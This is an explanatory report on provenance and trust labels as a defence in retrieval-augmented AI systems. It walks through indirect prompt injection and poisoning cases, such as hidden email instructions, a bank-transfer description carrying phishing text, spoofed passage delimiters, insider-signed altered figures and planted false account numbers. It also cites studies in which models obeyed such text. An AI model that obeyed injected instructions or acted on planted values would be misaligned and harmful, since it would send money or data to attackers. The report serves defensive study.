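# Trust, authority and provenance labels in retrieval-augmented systems: can a label stop a model acting on hostile text?

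## How does hostile text reach a model through retrieval?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model answer from documents outside its training data. Software searches a collection of text for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Researchers introduced the term in 2020. Companies now use the technique to build chatbots that answer from internal files, web pages or a customer's own records.

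Much of that text comes from outsiders, and some outsiders are hostile. One proposed protection is the provenance label, a mark that the system, rather than the text itself, supplies to record where a passage came from and how far to trust it. Trust here means how confident one can be that a text is what it appears to be, given who could have written or altered it. It differs from authority, which is how much a document counts as truth on a particular question. Only experiments can show whether a model behaves differently when it sees such a label.

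### From a stored document to a payment

A clerk in a company's accounts department asks an AI assistant to pay this month's invoice from a printing supplier. Software has already split the company's emails, contracts and invoices into chunks, typically a few sentences or paragraphs each. An embedding model, a smaller neural network, has turned each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A database stores the vectors alongside the text.

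When the clerk's request arrives, the software also turns it into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *d* of each chunk, often by the cosine of the angle between them, *q·d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖). It keeps the best few matches. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the chunk, so an email about the printer's payment details scores well because of its subject, even if a stranger wrote it.

Next the software builds the prompt, which is all the text the model will read, by joining the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the retrieved chunks. The model may reply in prose. It may also write a tool call, which names a function outside the model, such as one that sends a payment, and gives the details to pass to it. Ordinary code then runs the function. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next step. Tool results enter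 the prompt too, so an agent may read a lot of outside text that no user typed or saw.

An outsider needs very little access to get hostile text into a model's prompt. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a security test at the digital bank Bunq in which testers transferred two euro cents to a customer and put hostile text in the description field. When the customer asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the software fetched the description with the other transaction data, and the assistant could then show a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The testers' firm, Blue41, sells protection for AI agents and has an interest in alarming cases, but the route is still clear, since anyone who could send the customer money could write into the prompt.

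### One stream of tokens

A language model reads its prompt as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Database software has had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence, because they do not distinguish data from instructions internally and only ever predict the next token.

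Chat models have reserved tokens that mark the start of a system instruction or a user's turn. Vendors train models to give the marked parts different weight, but nothing in the input format forces a model to do so. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

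Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point mathematically. A model's first step is to swap each token for a vector, and it uses one table for all of them, so the word "you" becomes the same vector whether the developer or an attacker typed it. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal vectors and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, the two being equally common. The lowest error rate that any observer can achieve is

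P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ in the vectors they produce. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible observer still errs 5% of the time.

At the first layer, the vectors for developer and attacker text are certain to overlap because both groups use the same vocabulary. In deeper layers, a vector also carries information about position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. This is a gap because a model would have to separate the two kinds of text in those deeper layers. If the assumption holds, their theorem rules out a perfect guarantee inside models of this design. It does not estimate how often a particular model will fail, and it does not apply where code outside the model decides which actions are allowed.

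Attacks that exploit the shared stream have been called prompt injection since 2022. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks in which the attacker never interacts with the system directly but hides the instruction in content that the model will read later. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, where text hidden from the user on a web page was enough to affect the model. It also listed other routes, including emails, public code repositories and snippets that users copy from an attacker's site and paste into a chat.

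### Obeying an instruction, believing a falsehood

An attacker could write to the accounts department posing as the printer and include, in white text on a white background, an instruction for the assistant to forward the company's recent invoices to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, it has obeyed an instruction in a document.

Now suppose the email says only that the printer has changed banks, and gives a new account number that belongs to the attacker. It contains no instructions and nothing hidden. When the clerk next asks the assistant to pay the printer's invoice, the assistant does as asked and sends the money to the attacker. The model has "believed" a planted falsehood, meaning that the false value appears in its answer or action. Poisoning means planting either kind of text in a store from which a model later retrieves.

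Of the two, the false account number is much harder to screen for. Real suppliers change banks and announce it by email, as Motwani (2026) points out in *Ask, Forget, Repair*. The honest email and the fraudulent one can be identical except for the digits, so telling them apart requires knowing who sent each one.

Motwani ran six current models as a simulated back-office assistant and planted 150 items per model in the documents they read. With no defence in place, standing instructions to copy material to an outside address succeeded 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 30% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and never on the other four models. False values for a detail the user had never supplied succeeded between 44% and 100% of the time on five of the six models, while the sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5, saved hardly any planted material. The five models other than Llama saved something from 34 of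 290 planted documents with blunt, commanding wording, but from 132 of 250 with plain wording. The tests used simple templates in an invented workload, and a determined attacker would do better. Still, the pattern suggests that several current models already resist text that reads like an order, but are much less resistant to a plain false statement.

Criminals have long used such statements on people. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that Microsoft found in August 2026. The emails told accounts departments to make payments of nearly $50,000, and included a fabricated thread in which the recipient's chief executive forwarded invoices from the software company ServiceNow. An assistant that searches the same inbox would retrieve that thread.

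### Attacks on the open web and in email

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases. After they removed tutorials and news articles that only discuss such attacks, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further search services brought the total to roughly 15,400. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as HTML comments and metadata. Many had no criminal purpose. Some 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to detect AI bots, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation.

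Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their count is a lower bound. It is also biased toward commands, because they searched for stock phrases used to give them. A planted falsehood, such as a false account number, has no telltale wording to search for, so the figures exclude the second harm. This bias probably helps explain their finding that 99% of injections try to override the model's task.

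They then had 13 models summarise 100 of the affected pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text (8% for small models) and 1.1% of runs on pages that kept their HTML markup. Markup shows that a sentence was in a hidden comment, but many retrieval systems strip the markup before they split a page into chunks, and the sentence then looks like any other. The experiment tested only summarisation, so it doesn't show what an agent with tools would do.

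Google scanned the same archive and reported similar findings in April 2026. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to steer AI systems towards one business over another, and experiments by individual site owners. The category it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no absolute count.

Email attacks look closer to the printer's case. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users. Later that month, Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* listed an invoice fraud campaign that added prompt injection aimed at email agents. Both firms sell email protection. If their descriptions are accurate, some attackers now put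 a false invoice and a hidden instruction in the same message.

### What an agent remembers

An agent that serves the same people for weeks usually has a long-term memory of short notes, which it writes itself and its software retrieves in later sessions. The agent or its software occasionally rewrites or merges these notes, a step called consolidation. In Motwani's simulation, consolidation happened every five sessions and kept the newest value when several notes concerned the same topic.

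In the printer example, the assistant reads the email in March and notes the new account number. Consolidation then merges this note with the old, correct one and keeps the newer number. When the clerk asks for a payment in April, the assistant uses the attacker's account, although the email may no longer be available. Motwani left gaps of 1 to 40 sessions between the planted document and the request that depended on it. Greshake and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that an injection could persist across sessions by getting itself copied into memory.

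*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, recommends that every memory carry a record, created when the memory is written, of its source type, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence and how the text was transformed. Without that record, a later check can use only the memory's text, which an attacker may have written.

### The form of a label

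In a prompt, a label can be as simple as a few lines around the passage:

```
BEGIN PASSAGE k7Qx92mV
source: email from outside the company
received: 12 November 2026
trust: untrusted
(text of the printer's email)
END PASSAGE k7Qx92mV
```

The text between the markers is an untrusted span. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two other ways to mark one. Delimiters are symbols placed before and after the text, and datamarking repeats a special token throughout it. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the instructions, to keep the model from mistaking any part of the document for part of those instructions.

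The code that fetched the passage assigns the label based on the channel the passage came through. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a Google system that inserts marker tokens every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, because an attacker could control all three. The system does not have to assess whether the email looks suspicious.

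The channel through which text arrives does not always identify its author. In Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl data, site operators planted about four-fifths of the injections. Other people posted the rest on sites they did not run, for example in job adverts or comments. A label that recorded only the website would give the wrong author for these.

A label gives no protection if the attacker can write one. If the closing marker were always the same symbol, an attacker who knew it could put it halfway through an email. Everything after it would then appear to be outside the untrusted span, as if the developer had written it. The attacker could also add a new label there describing the rest as trusted. Khodayari and colleagues found a related but cruder tactic on a single website, where 540 pages carried text declaring them the authoritative source on their subject and instructing AI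 systems to trust no other.

The usual remedy is a one-time random marker, like the eight characters in the example. The software generates a new one for each request, after the email has been written, so the email's author would have to guess it from about 200 trillion possibilities. The author can still imitate the marker without matching it, and a convincing fake boundary may still sway the model, because a model that predicts tokens doesn't compare strings exactly. Pant and colleagues point out more generally that delimiters travel in the same channel as the text they enclose. The system can also keep a copy of the label outside the prompt, in the passage's database entry. The email's text can't alter that copy, but only code will read it, not the model.

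### Two measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Legitimate task success is the share of legitimate requests that the system completes correctly. Either figure alone can mislead. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, included a control with the memory switched off, in which every model scored zero on both measures. In the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed only 0.2% of injections when they received the server's raw response, but 25.8% of those runs ended in an error because the input was too long for some of the models. The low rate therefore doesn't by itself show strong resistance.

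Attack success rates from different experiments are seldom directly comparable. Khodayari and colleagues score one model's summary of one page. Motwani counts a planted item as successful if it takes effect in any later request, which gives it many more chances to succeed. Success rates on legitimate requests also depend on what is counted. Motwani reports requests that the agent completes unaided separately from those where it must first ask the user a question. If the two were combined, an agent that asked about every payment would look both safe and useful.

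## How does trust in a document differ from its authority?

The printer's email is labelled "untrusted" because anyone outside the company could have sent it. The label doesn't show whether the printer has really changed banks, and it neither gives nor withholds permission to pay anyone. Writers on AI security use "trust" and "authority" loosely for who could have sent a message, whether it is true, and whether it permits an action.

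This report uses both terms narrowly. Trust concerns who could have written or altered a text, and authority concerns how much weight the text carries in deciding what is true on a given question. Authority matters when a system combines several sources or finds that they disagree. These are working definitions, since retrieval research has no agreed pair of terms for the distinction.

Archivists make a very similar distinction. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Duranti calls a record authentic if it is the document it claims to be, and reliable if a reader can treat it as the fact it records. A reliable certificate of citizenship, for example, can stand in for the fact that somebody is a citizen. Reliability depends on how complete the record is and how tightly an institution controls its creation. Proof of authenticity doesn't make a record more reliable, so an electronic seal on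 a carelessly written message shows only that nobody has tampered with it. According to *The logic of archival authenticity*, the international records management standard ISO 15489 also lists undisputed origin, freedom from alteration, and accuracy as separate properties. Trust, as used here, covers both origin and freedom from alteration.

Authority isn't quite the same as reliability in Duranti's sense, which depends on how people made the record. A document's authority changes with the question being asked. A printer's price list is the best source on what that printer charges but a poor one on whether a competitor is cheaper.

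### Four documents about one payment

Suppose the clerk's assistant searches for material on paying the printer and finds the four documents below.

| Document | Trust | Authority | If the clerk asks a question | If the clerk asks for an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The printer's signed price list | High | High, on the printer's prices | Give the price and name the list | Check the invoice against the list before paying |
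| A colleague's rough draft of new payment rules, on a wiki that only staff can edit | High | Low | Answer from the rules in force, and mention the draft as a draft | Keep to the rules in force |
| A copy of the company's official payment policy, forwarded by a stranger | Low | High for the original, unproven for the copy | Find the original and answer from it, or else attribute the wording to an outsider's copy | Wait until the original turns up |
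| An anonymous forum post about the printer's new bank | Low | Low | Leave it out, or report it as an unconfirmed claim | Ignore it, and suggest that the clerk ring the printer |

The draft is what it appears to be, a colleague's unfinished thoughts. Restricting who can edit the wiki keeps strangers out but doesn't make the draft policy. However, Duranti notes that some official drafts, after rounds of dated corrections and approvals, are often as reliable as the final document. Software that has only the wiki's edit permissions can't distinguish such a draft from a page of notes, so it would need a separate record of each page's status.

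In the case of the forwarded policy, "the document" could mean the original or the copy. The original determines what the company allows. The copy has the same authority only if it is faithful, and a stranger could have changed one line. In Duranti's account of copies, an official who authenticates a copy gives it the force of the original and no more, so authentication does not give force to a copy of a worthless draft.

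Whether a copy is faithful is a question of historical fact. In *On URIs and trust*, a note about the reliability of web addresses, Rees and Thompson (2010) point out that libraries and courts identify a document by its author, date, title and publisher, and that anyone can verify the match against copies in independent libraries. An assistant could similarly look for the policy in the company's own files. A successful check would establish which document the assistant has, but not whether the policy is sensible, current or relevant to the printer.

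Some software already treats authority as an order of preference. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that tags every chunk as official website, curated FAQ or community forum. It searches the official pages first, then the FAQ, then the forum, and moves to the next source only when it finds no confident match. Using the same order for every question is a bit crude. Official pages should come first for application deadlines, but an applicant who wants to know whether a hall of residence is noisy might learn more from the forum.

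### A valid signature on a wrong number

A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that someone holding the secret key signed that exact text. This is good evidence for trust, but it doesn't show whether the text is right. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an industry specification for recording where media files come from, is likewise limited to checking that provenance information belongs to the file, has the correct form and has not been tampered with.

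In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) studied what happens when the signer is the attacker. In the paper's example, a US government assistant answers questions about tax and benefits. An employee with valid credentials changes the standard deduction (the income a taxpayer can subtract before tax) in a guidance document from $15,000 to $15,500, then signs the document. Patil proves that a defence which checks signatures but not content does no better against this employee than no defence at all, because the employee's valid key lets the altered document pass the check.

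An insider who can sign documents is a problem for trust as well as for authority. A careful trust label would account for how many people hold the signing key, because any of them could have altered the text. But an honest employee who mistypes a figure and signs the document produces the same file as an insider who changes the figure on purpose, and stricter control of the keys would not catch the mistake.

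The retrieval software won't notice either. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 left the passage's vector almost where it was, with a cosine similarity of 0.9997 to the original. Changing it to $65,000 gave 0.9998. Patil explains this with a bound on how far the vector can move,

‖*η*(*d′*) − *η*(*d*)‖ ≤ (*t*/*n*) · *B*

where *η*(*d*) and *η*(*d′*) are the vectors of the original and altered passages, *t* is the number of tokens in the altered figure, *n* is the number in the whole passage, and *B* is the largest change in any one token's vector. A figure takes up few tokens, so its effect gets averaged away, and the size of the sum of money doesn't appear in the formula. The proof assumes that only the figure's own tokens change their vectors. That isn't strictly true of models in which each token's vector depends on its neighbours. The measurements are convincing without it: none of 174 altered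 passages moved as far as 0.05 under either of two embedding models.

Patil's remedy is to compare the numbers themselves. Software extracts each dollar amount or percentage, identifies what it refers to, and looks up the same item in other sources. If three sources give $15,000 and the new document gives $15,500, the software blocks the passage. In a test with 430 altered figures from US tax authority publications, it caught every one, while an embedding-based check missed 82%.

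The perfect score is partly due to the design of the test. Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, as 86 of the 199 kinds of figure on record did. Where no other source mentions a figure, the software can only mark it unverified. An attacker who knew about the check could also get past it by writing the number in words or as "$15.5K", and the comparison gives the wrong answer once most of the sources are corrupt. Even so, this is the right kind of check for the problem, because it tests which value should count as true, regardless of who signed the page.

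### Permission to act

Besides being genuine and being correct, content has a third property, permission to act, which is whether it may cause an action such as a payment or an email. A document can have the first two without the third. Suppose a printing firm sends a company a signed email that says, truthfully, that an invoice is due on Friday. The company's assistant may pass the date on to the clerk, but it shouldn't pay because of the email, since the printing firm has no say over how the company spends its money. The clerk's request does have permission to act, even if the clerk is unsure of the firm's account number and would be a poor source for it.

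Permission has to cover the details of an action. The instruction "Pay the printer" contains no account number, so the assistant must look one up, and whoever supplies the number decides where the money goes. A company could let the assistant learn about the printer from any source but accept account numbers only from the company's own register of suppliers. In the test cases of *When Memory Becomes Authority*, the user's later request omits the crucial value, so the agent has to find it in memory. The benchmark records the text that establishes a claim separately from any text in which the user authorises the use of that claim.

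### What other papers mean by authority

*When Memory Becomes Authority* uses "authority" for permission to act. Each label *ℓ* has a set Π(*ℓ*) of permitted uses. A calendar tool may attest that a time slot is free, but this doesn't permit the agent to conclude that the user wants to book it. The paper states that a label is "not a ranking of truth, confidence, or general usefulness". An agent may store a claim with the lowest label, "unendorsed", and quote it with its source, but it can't let the claim determine a protected detail of an action without the user's approval.

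The labels depend on a policy that the operator chooses. The benchmark's strict policy gives the lowest label to everything that comes from a tool, so even an accurate calendar couldn't set the time of a booking unless the user agreed.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, also ties authority to action. The channel a text arrived through determines whether it can trigger an action, regardless of its wording. Text without that authority can still contribute facts to an answer, but it may not overrule a more trusted source. If it is the only source for a fact, the answer should attribute the fact to it.

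Librarians and psychologists use these words in another sense. Sahut and Tricot (2017) propose definitions of three terms for how people judge sources. Credibility is a quality that readers grant to information, depending on whether they think it is true. Trust is a relationship in which a reader recognises that a source can produce credible information. Authority is a source's accepted power to change a reader's opinions, knowledge and decisions.

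In Sahut and Tricot's model, a source can gain trust from authority, as when a university or academy lends it standing and readers therefore believe what it publishes. A source can also gain authority when enough readers repeatedly find it accurate and come to trust it. Wikipedia started without institutional backing, so it had to build authority through readers' trust while many teachers were telling students not to use it. Its editors responded partly by citing established sources, which Sahut and Tricot call importing an external authority.

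Their "authority" is fairly close to the sense used here, but it describes how much readers let a source influence them, which may be more or less than the source deserves. Their "trust" differs more, because it concerns a source's competence and honesty and assumes the reader knows which source the text came from. The source of a passage in a model's prompt is often in doubt.

A fourth usage comes from research on retrieval. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) treats authority as a property of the publisher that doesn't depend on what the page says. In its example, a system finds that the Mayo Clinic and several lifestyle blogs disagree about whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. The paper measures a website's authority with PageRank, which scores a page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. For films, songs and basketball players, it counts the language editions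 of Wikipedia that have an article on each one. Both methods measure prominence regardless of the question being asked, and prominence is at best a rough guide to accuracy.

They asked models to score websites for authority, first from the domain name alone and then with some text from the page. Adding the text usually made the scores less accurate. When Qwen3-8B, a small model, judged sites in a list, the correlation between its scores and the PageRank levels fell from 0.67 to 0.29. This is a reason to store authority in a separate field rather than have a model infer it from text that the page's author controls.

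### One score for two jobs

Some systems merge trust and authority into one number. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, rank retrieved documents by

score = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

where provenance depends on the document's source tag, consistency on its agreement with the other documents, and relevance on its match with the question. Take each part to run from 0 to 1. The colleague's draft earns full marks for provenance and relevance but contradicts the rules in force, so it scores 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. A faithful copy of the policy from a stranger earns nothing for provenance and full marks for the rest, which comes to 0.55. The draft ranks higher, although the copy has the right answer. Under these weights a trusted tag is also enough to keep a document in the results whatever it contains, which would suit Patil's insider perfectly.

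A single ranking of channels has a similar weakness. Shkolnikov's system ranks retrieved documents above web pages and uses the same order to settle disagreements between them. That order is sensible when the web page contains a planted command, but it gives the wrong answer when the company's handbook has last year's tax rate and the tax authority's website has the current one.

Merging trust and authority can also hide information the clerk should have. If a filter drops the printer's email because it came from outside, and the printer has in fact changed banks, the assistant will pay into a closed account. If trust and authority were recorded separately, the assistant could report the claim, name the sender and hold the payment.

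### Do people keep the two apart?

The distinction may be too fine for practical use, because people judge whether something is true mostly by who said it. Sahut and Tricot cite experiments in which readers found encyclopedia articles less credible under Wikipedia's name than under Britannica's, a difference that the quality of the articles did not explain.

Military intelligence uses a two-part label that dates from the 1940s. An officer gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its content. The NATO standard, in a text posted by Dragos, requires officers to consider the two independently. Information from the same "usually reliable" source might get B2 if it is probably true and B6 if nobody can judge its truth.

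Officers have found it hard to rate a source's reliability separately from a report's accuracy. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, cites a US Army field exercise in which matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of all ratings. B2 alone made up 74%, which may mean that many officers were writing down a stock answer. In Samet's own study of 37 officers, about three-quarters treated the two ratings as highly correlated. Samet suggested replacing them with one number, the likelihood that the report is true.

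Yet the same officers relied much more on the content rating than on the source rating when they estimated whether a report was true. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found a sharper separation between accuracy and trustworthiness among 74 Canadian and British analysts. The analysts rated a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) as more likely to be accurate than an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5), but they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. The difference in accuracy ratings was small, and it disappeared among 175 people without intelligence training, who still rated the reliable source's report as more trustworthy. NATO's letter grade also describes a source's past performance, not who could have altered the text, so the parallel with provenance labels is loose. Still, people seem able to judge accuracy and trustworthiness separately when the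 question calls for it.

Samet's single number is a reasonable thing to want when the question is purely one of fact. It can be written as

*p* = *t* · *a* + (1 − *t*) · *b*

where *t* is the probability that the text is genuine, *a* is the probability that its claim is true if it is genuine, and *b* is the probability that the claim is true if it isn't. Trust enters through *t* and authority through *a*. Suppose that any forged text is false, so *b* is 0. With invented figures, a colleague's draft might have *t* = 0.99 and *a* = 0.6, and a stranger's copy of the policy *t* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.99. Both come out at 0.594. If the assistant then finds the original policy and it matches, the copy's figure rises to 0.99. Confirming who wrote the draft raises its figure only to 0.6. A system that had stored 0.594 for each would have no way to know which check was worth making, and it still wouldn't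 know whether either document could authorise a payment.

Among honest documents, trust and authority probably rise and fall together, since organisations tend to keep their official texts where few people can edit them. An attacker has good reason to break that pattern by sending something that looks like official policy from an account that anyone could open. Judging a document by its source doesn't avoid this problem. Someone who believes an article because it comes from Britannica is relying on Britannica's authority and also assuming that Britannica wrote it. That assumption is safe for a printed volume on a library shelf, but not for a retrieved chunk, where a stranger could have typed Britannica's name.

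## Why can a reference lower trust but never raise it?

A stranger's email might refer to a page on the company's staff wiki that supposedly confirms the printer's new account number. A wiki page might link to a public forum, and an agent might open the link, summarise both pages and save the summary. Software that labels text by trust needs a rule for these cases. Usually this is the lowest-trust rule, which gives anything derived from several inputs the trust level of the least trusted one. The rule comes from work on military computers in the 1970s.

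### The low-water mark

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Ken Biba wrote for the US Air Force, is about protecting important data from sabotage. Every program and file gets an integrity level, which works much like trust in a provenance label. Sabotage can be direct, as when a hostile program overwrites an important file, or indirect, as when a legitimate program reads bad data and copies it into that file.

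A "low-water mark" policy stops both kinds. When a program *s* reads a file *o*, the program's level *il*(*s*) changes to

*il′*(*s*) = min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*))

and from then on the program may change only files at or below its new level. A program that starts at "top secret" and reads a "secret" file becomes a "secret" program, so it can no longer write to top-secret files.

MITRE also considered allowing the write and lowering the file's level instead. It thought this unsuitable for a computer system, because careless programs would lower every file to the lowest level and the policy would reveal improper changes without preventing them. An audit version only computes the lowest level of any information that could have gone into a file, which is almost exactly what a provenance label on a summary records. This version enforces nothing, so separate code has to do any blocking.

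Young points out in *Modeling Integrity* that most people who refer to "the Biba model" mean a stricter policy from the same report. That policy forbids a program from reading anything below its own level, so an assistant under it couldn't open the printer's invoices.

For retrieved text, the rule is

*t*(result) = min(*t*(*x*₁), …, *t*(*x*ₙ))

where *t* is trust and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the inputs. The inputs are normally everything in the model's prompt, since nobody can reliably tell which passages shaped the output. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this as the default for agents and admits that it errs on the side of caution.

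The minimum must also include the trust level of the program that does the rewriting. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's work, notes that a program can't leak a secret it hasn't read but can corrupt data without reading anything bad. For example, a model can miscopy an account number from a perfect source. The examples below assume the rewriter has the highest trust level.

### Why a chain cannot climb

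Suppose a wiki page links to a forum post. Everyone who could edit the post before the link was added still can. The wiki's editors now have some influence too, since they could have linked to a different post. Trust depends on how many people might have interfered, and the link has increased that number, which no ordinary reference can reduce.

An agent that reaches a document *d* through the referring pages *r*₁ to *r*ₖ should therefore use

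*t*(*d* via path) = min(*t*(*d*), *t*(*r*₁), …, *t*(*r*ₖ))

The proof that no chain ends above its lowest member is by induction. Let *T*ₙ be the trust of what the agent holds after *n* sources, and *m*ₙ the lowest trust among those sources. With one source, *T*₁ = *m*₁. Now suppose that *T*ₙ = *m*ₙ. The next quotation, link or summary combines what the agent already holds with one more source, so

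*T*ₙ₊₁ = min(*T*ₙ, *t*(*x*ₙ₊₁)) = min(*m*ₙ, *t*(*x*ₙ₊₁)) = *m*ₙ₊₁

The equality therefore holds for a chain of any length. It also holds when two chains merge, because the smaller of their minimums is the lowest member of the two chains combined.

MITRE proved the equivalent for files. If each program in a chain reads one file and changes the next, the last file's trust level can't be higher than the first's. When two levels can't be ranked against each other, such as those of a finance archive and a legal archive, anything derived from both takes the highest level that is no higher than either. Both proofs require the software to account for every step, which it may not do when a model rewrites text.

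### Three levels of trust

Suppose a company gives its staff wiki a trust of 3, files from a business partner 2 and a public forum 1.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a link from a wiki page to a forum post | min(3, 1) | 1 |
| Reads a forum post whose author writes that the wiki has approved it | 1 | 1 |
| Summarises the wiki page and the forum post together | min(3, 1) | 1 |
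| Summarises the wiki page and a partner's file together | min(3, 2) | 2 |
| Follows a link from a forum post to a genuine wiki page | min(3, 1) | 1 for the path |

The forum author who mentions the wiki's approval may be telling the truth. The agent can check the wiki, and if the approval is there, the agent has a statement with a trust of 3. Until then, it has only a forum user's claim that the approval exists.

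Some sentences in the summary probably come entirely from the wiki. The rule still gives the whole text a trust of 1, because the model had the forum post in its context throughout and the post could have affected any sentence. Software could avoid this by having the model summarise each page in a separate run and keeping a label on each part.

### Influence on the text and influence on the choice

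In the last row of the table, the wiki page gets less trust because a forum user chose it, even though no forum user can change its text. Suppose the wiki still has an old page saying that invoices under $5,000 need no second approval, a rule the company has since withdrawn. A forum user who links to that page as "the current rules" could lead an agent to skip a check, although the page itself is genuine company text.

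A system can record the two kinds of influence separately. Content trust depends on who could have altered the page's text, and choice trust depends on who could have affected its selection. The wiki page would have a content trust of 3 and a choice trust of 1, and the path formula gives the lower of the two. Content trust is enough if the assistant only quotes the page with its date, but a payment that relies on the page needs both.

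The agent can remove the forum user's influence on the choice by searching the wiki again with only the clerk's original request. If the search also covered the forum, forum users could still affect the results by posting passages that displace better ones.

Some recent systems track this influence. *SPA* (2026) checks an agent's plan as if it were a computer program. If untrusted data decides whether a step runs, the step inherits that data's low label, even if all its own data is trusted. *Trident* (2026) handles the less obvious case of a search. Suppose an assistant searches the text of all emails and then looks up the matching records in a trusted database. The records are genuine, but whoever wrote the emails influenced which ones came back. *Trident* either hides the result from the model that plans the task or counts the disclosure against a fixed budget, which limits how much untrusted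 text can steer the plan.

### What a trusted page can pass on

A staff member might write on the wiki that a partner's file "is the official price list". This can reasonably give the file authority on prices, because the company has decided which list counts. The file's trust is still 2, because the same people at the partner firm can still change the prices in it. They also have more reason to do so now, since the assistant will prefer this list to others.

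Finding the right document doesn't show that it is official. In one experiment in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), the search found every policy that applied. A model working directly from the results could still choose the right action but cite a policy that wasn't in force, despite instructions to reject such policies. A system with a separate step for deciding which record applied did better, but the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from that step or from the permanent record of its decision.

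The declaration of authority has its own trust level. If a forum user calls the same file official, the declaration has a trust level of 1 and the assistant should give it little weight. *AIRGuard* (2026) applies a similar test to permission to act, which it calls authority. Every grant of permission must name a trusted issuer, and the software rejects an issuer's name that comes from a web page or a tool's output.

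### A link with a fingerprint

One kind of reference does seem to raise trust. *Toward Efficient Web Publishing with Provenance of Information Using Trusty URIs* (Aloufi and Alsewari, 2021) describes web addresses that contain a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document's contents that changes if the document changes. Suppose a staff editor reads a forum post, finds it sound and links to it from the wiki with its hash. The agent downloads the post and computes the hash again. If it matches the one in the link, nobody on the forum has altered the text since the editor approved it, and the agent can reasonably give it a trust of 3.

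This doesn't break the lowest-trust rule, because the editor could have pasted the post into the wiki with the same effect. Endorsement means raising the trust of specific content through a decision made outside that content. Here the editor has endorsed an exact sequence of bytes, and the hash only ensures that the agent reads those same bytes.

A hash, like a signature, doesn't show that the text is right, so using a script to add one to every outgoing link doesn't endorse the linked text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about tamper-evident formats for agent memory. The agent must also take the hash from the trusted page. Aloufi and Alsewari acknowledge that someone who changes a document can also update its hash, and that only a comparison with copies elsewhere will expose this.

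The editor's approval also doesn't cover whatever the post links to. If the post contains an ordinary link to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet's owner can edit it without changing the post's hash. Aloufi and Alsewari require the reader to verify each linked page in turn.

### Where links do raise standing

Search engines have long treated links as recommendations. *Modeling trust on the AI-slop web* (van Stegeren, 2026) describes plans for a personal search engine that would score pages by whether trusted bloggers link to them, to get past the mass of machine-written text. The post cites PageRank, which Google used in the 1990s, and Advogato, an early social network whose members vouched for one another. In systems like these, each good reference raises the standing of a page or person.

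Link counts are a rough guide to authority, but attackers could exploit them if they were used to measure trust. Anyone who can create pages can create links that raise a page's standing. An attacker could also plant a link in the comments on a respected site, or publish a helpful page, collect links to it and then replace the text. Under the lowest-trust rule, a forum post stays at trust level 1 even if a thousand other forum posts recommend it. The rule also ignores agreement between independent sources. Such agreement is good evidence that a claim is true, but an attacker can fake it with two accounts.

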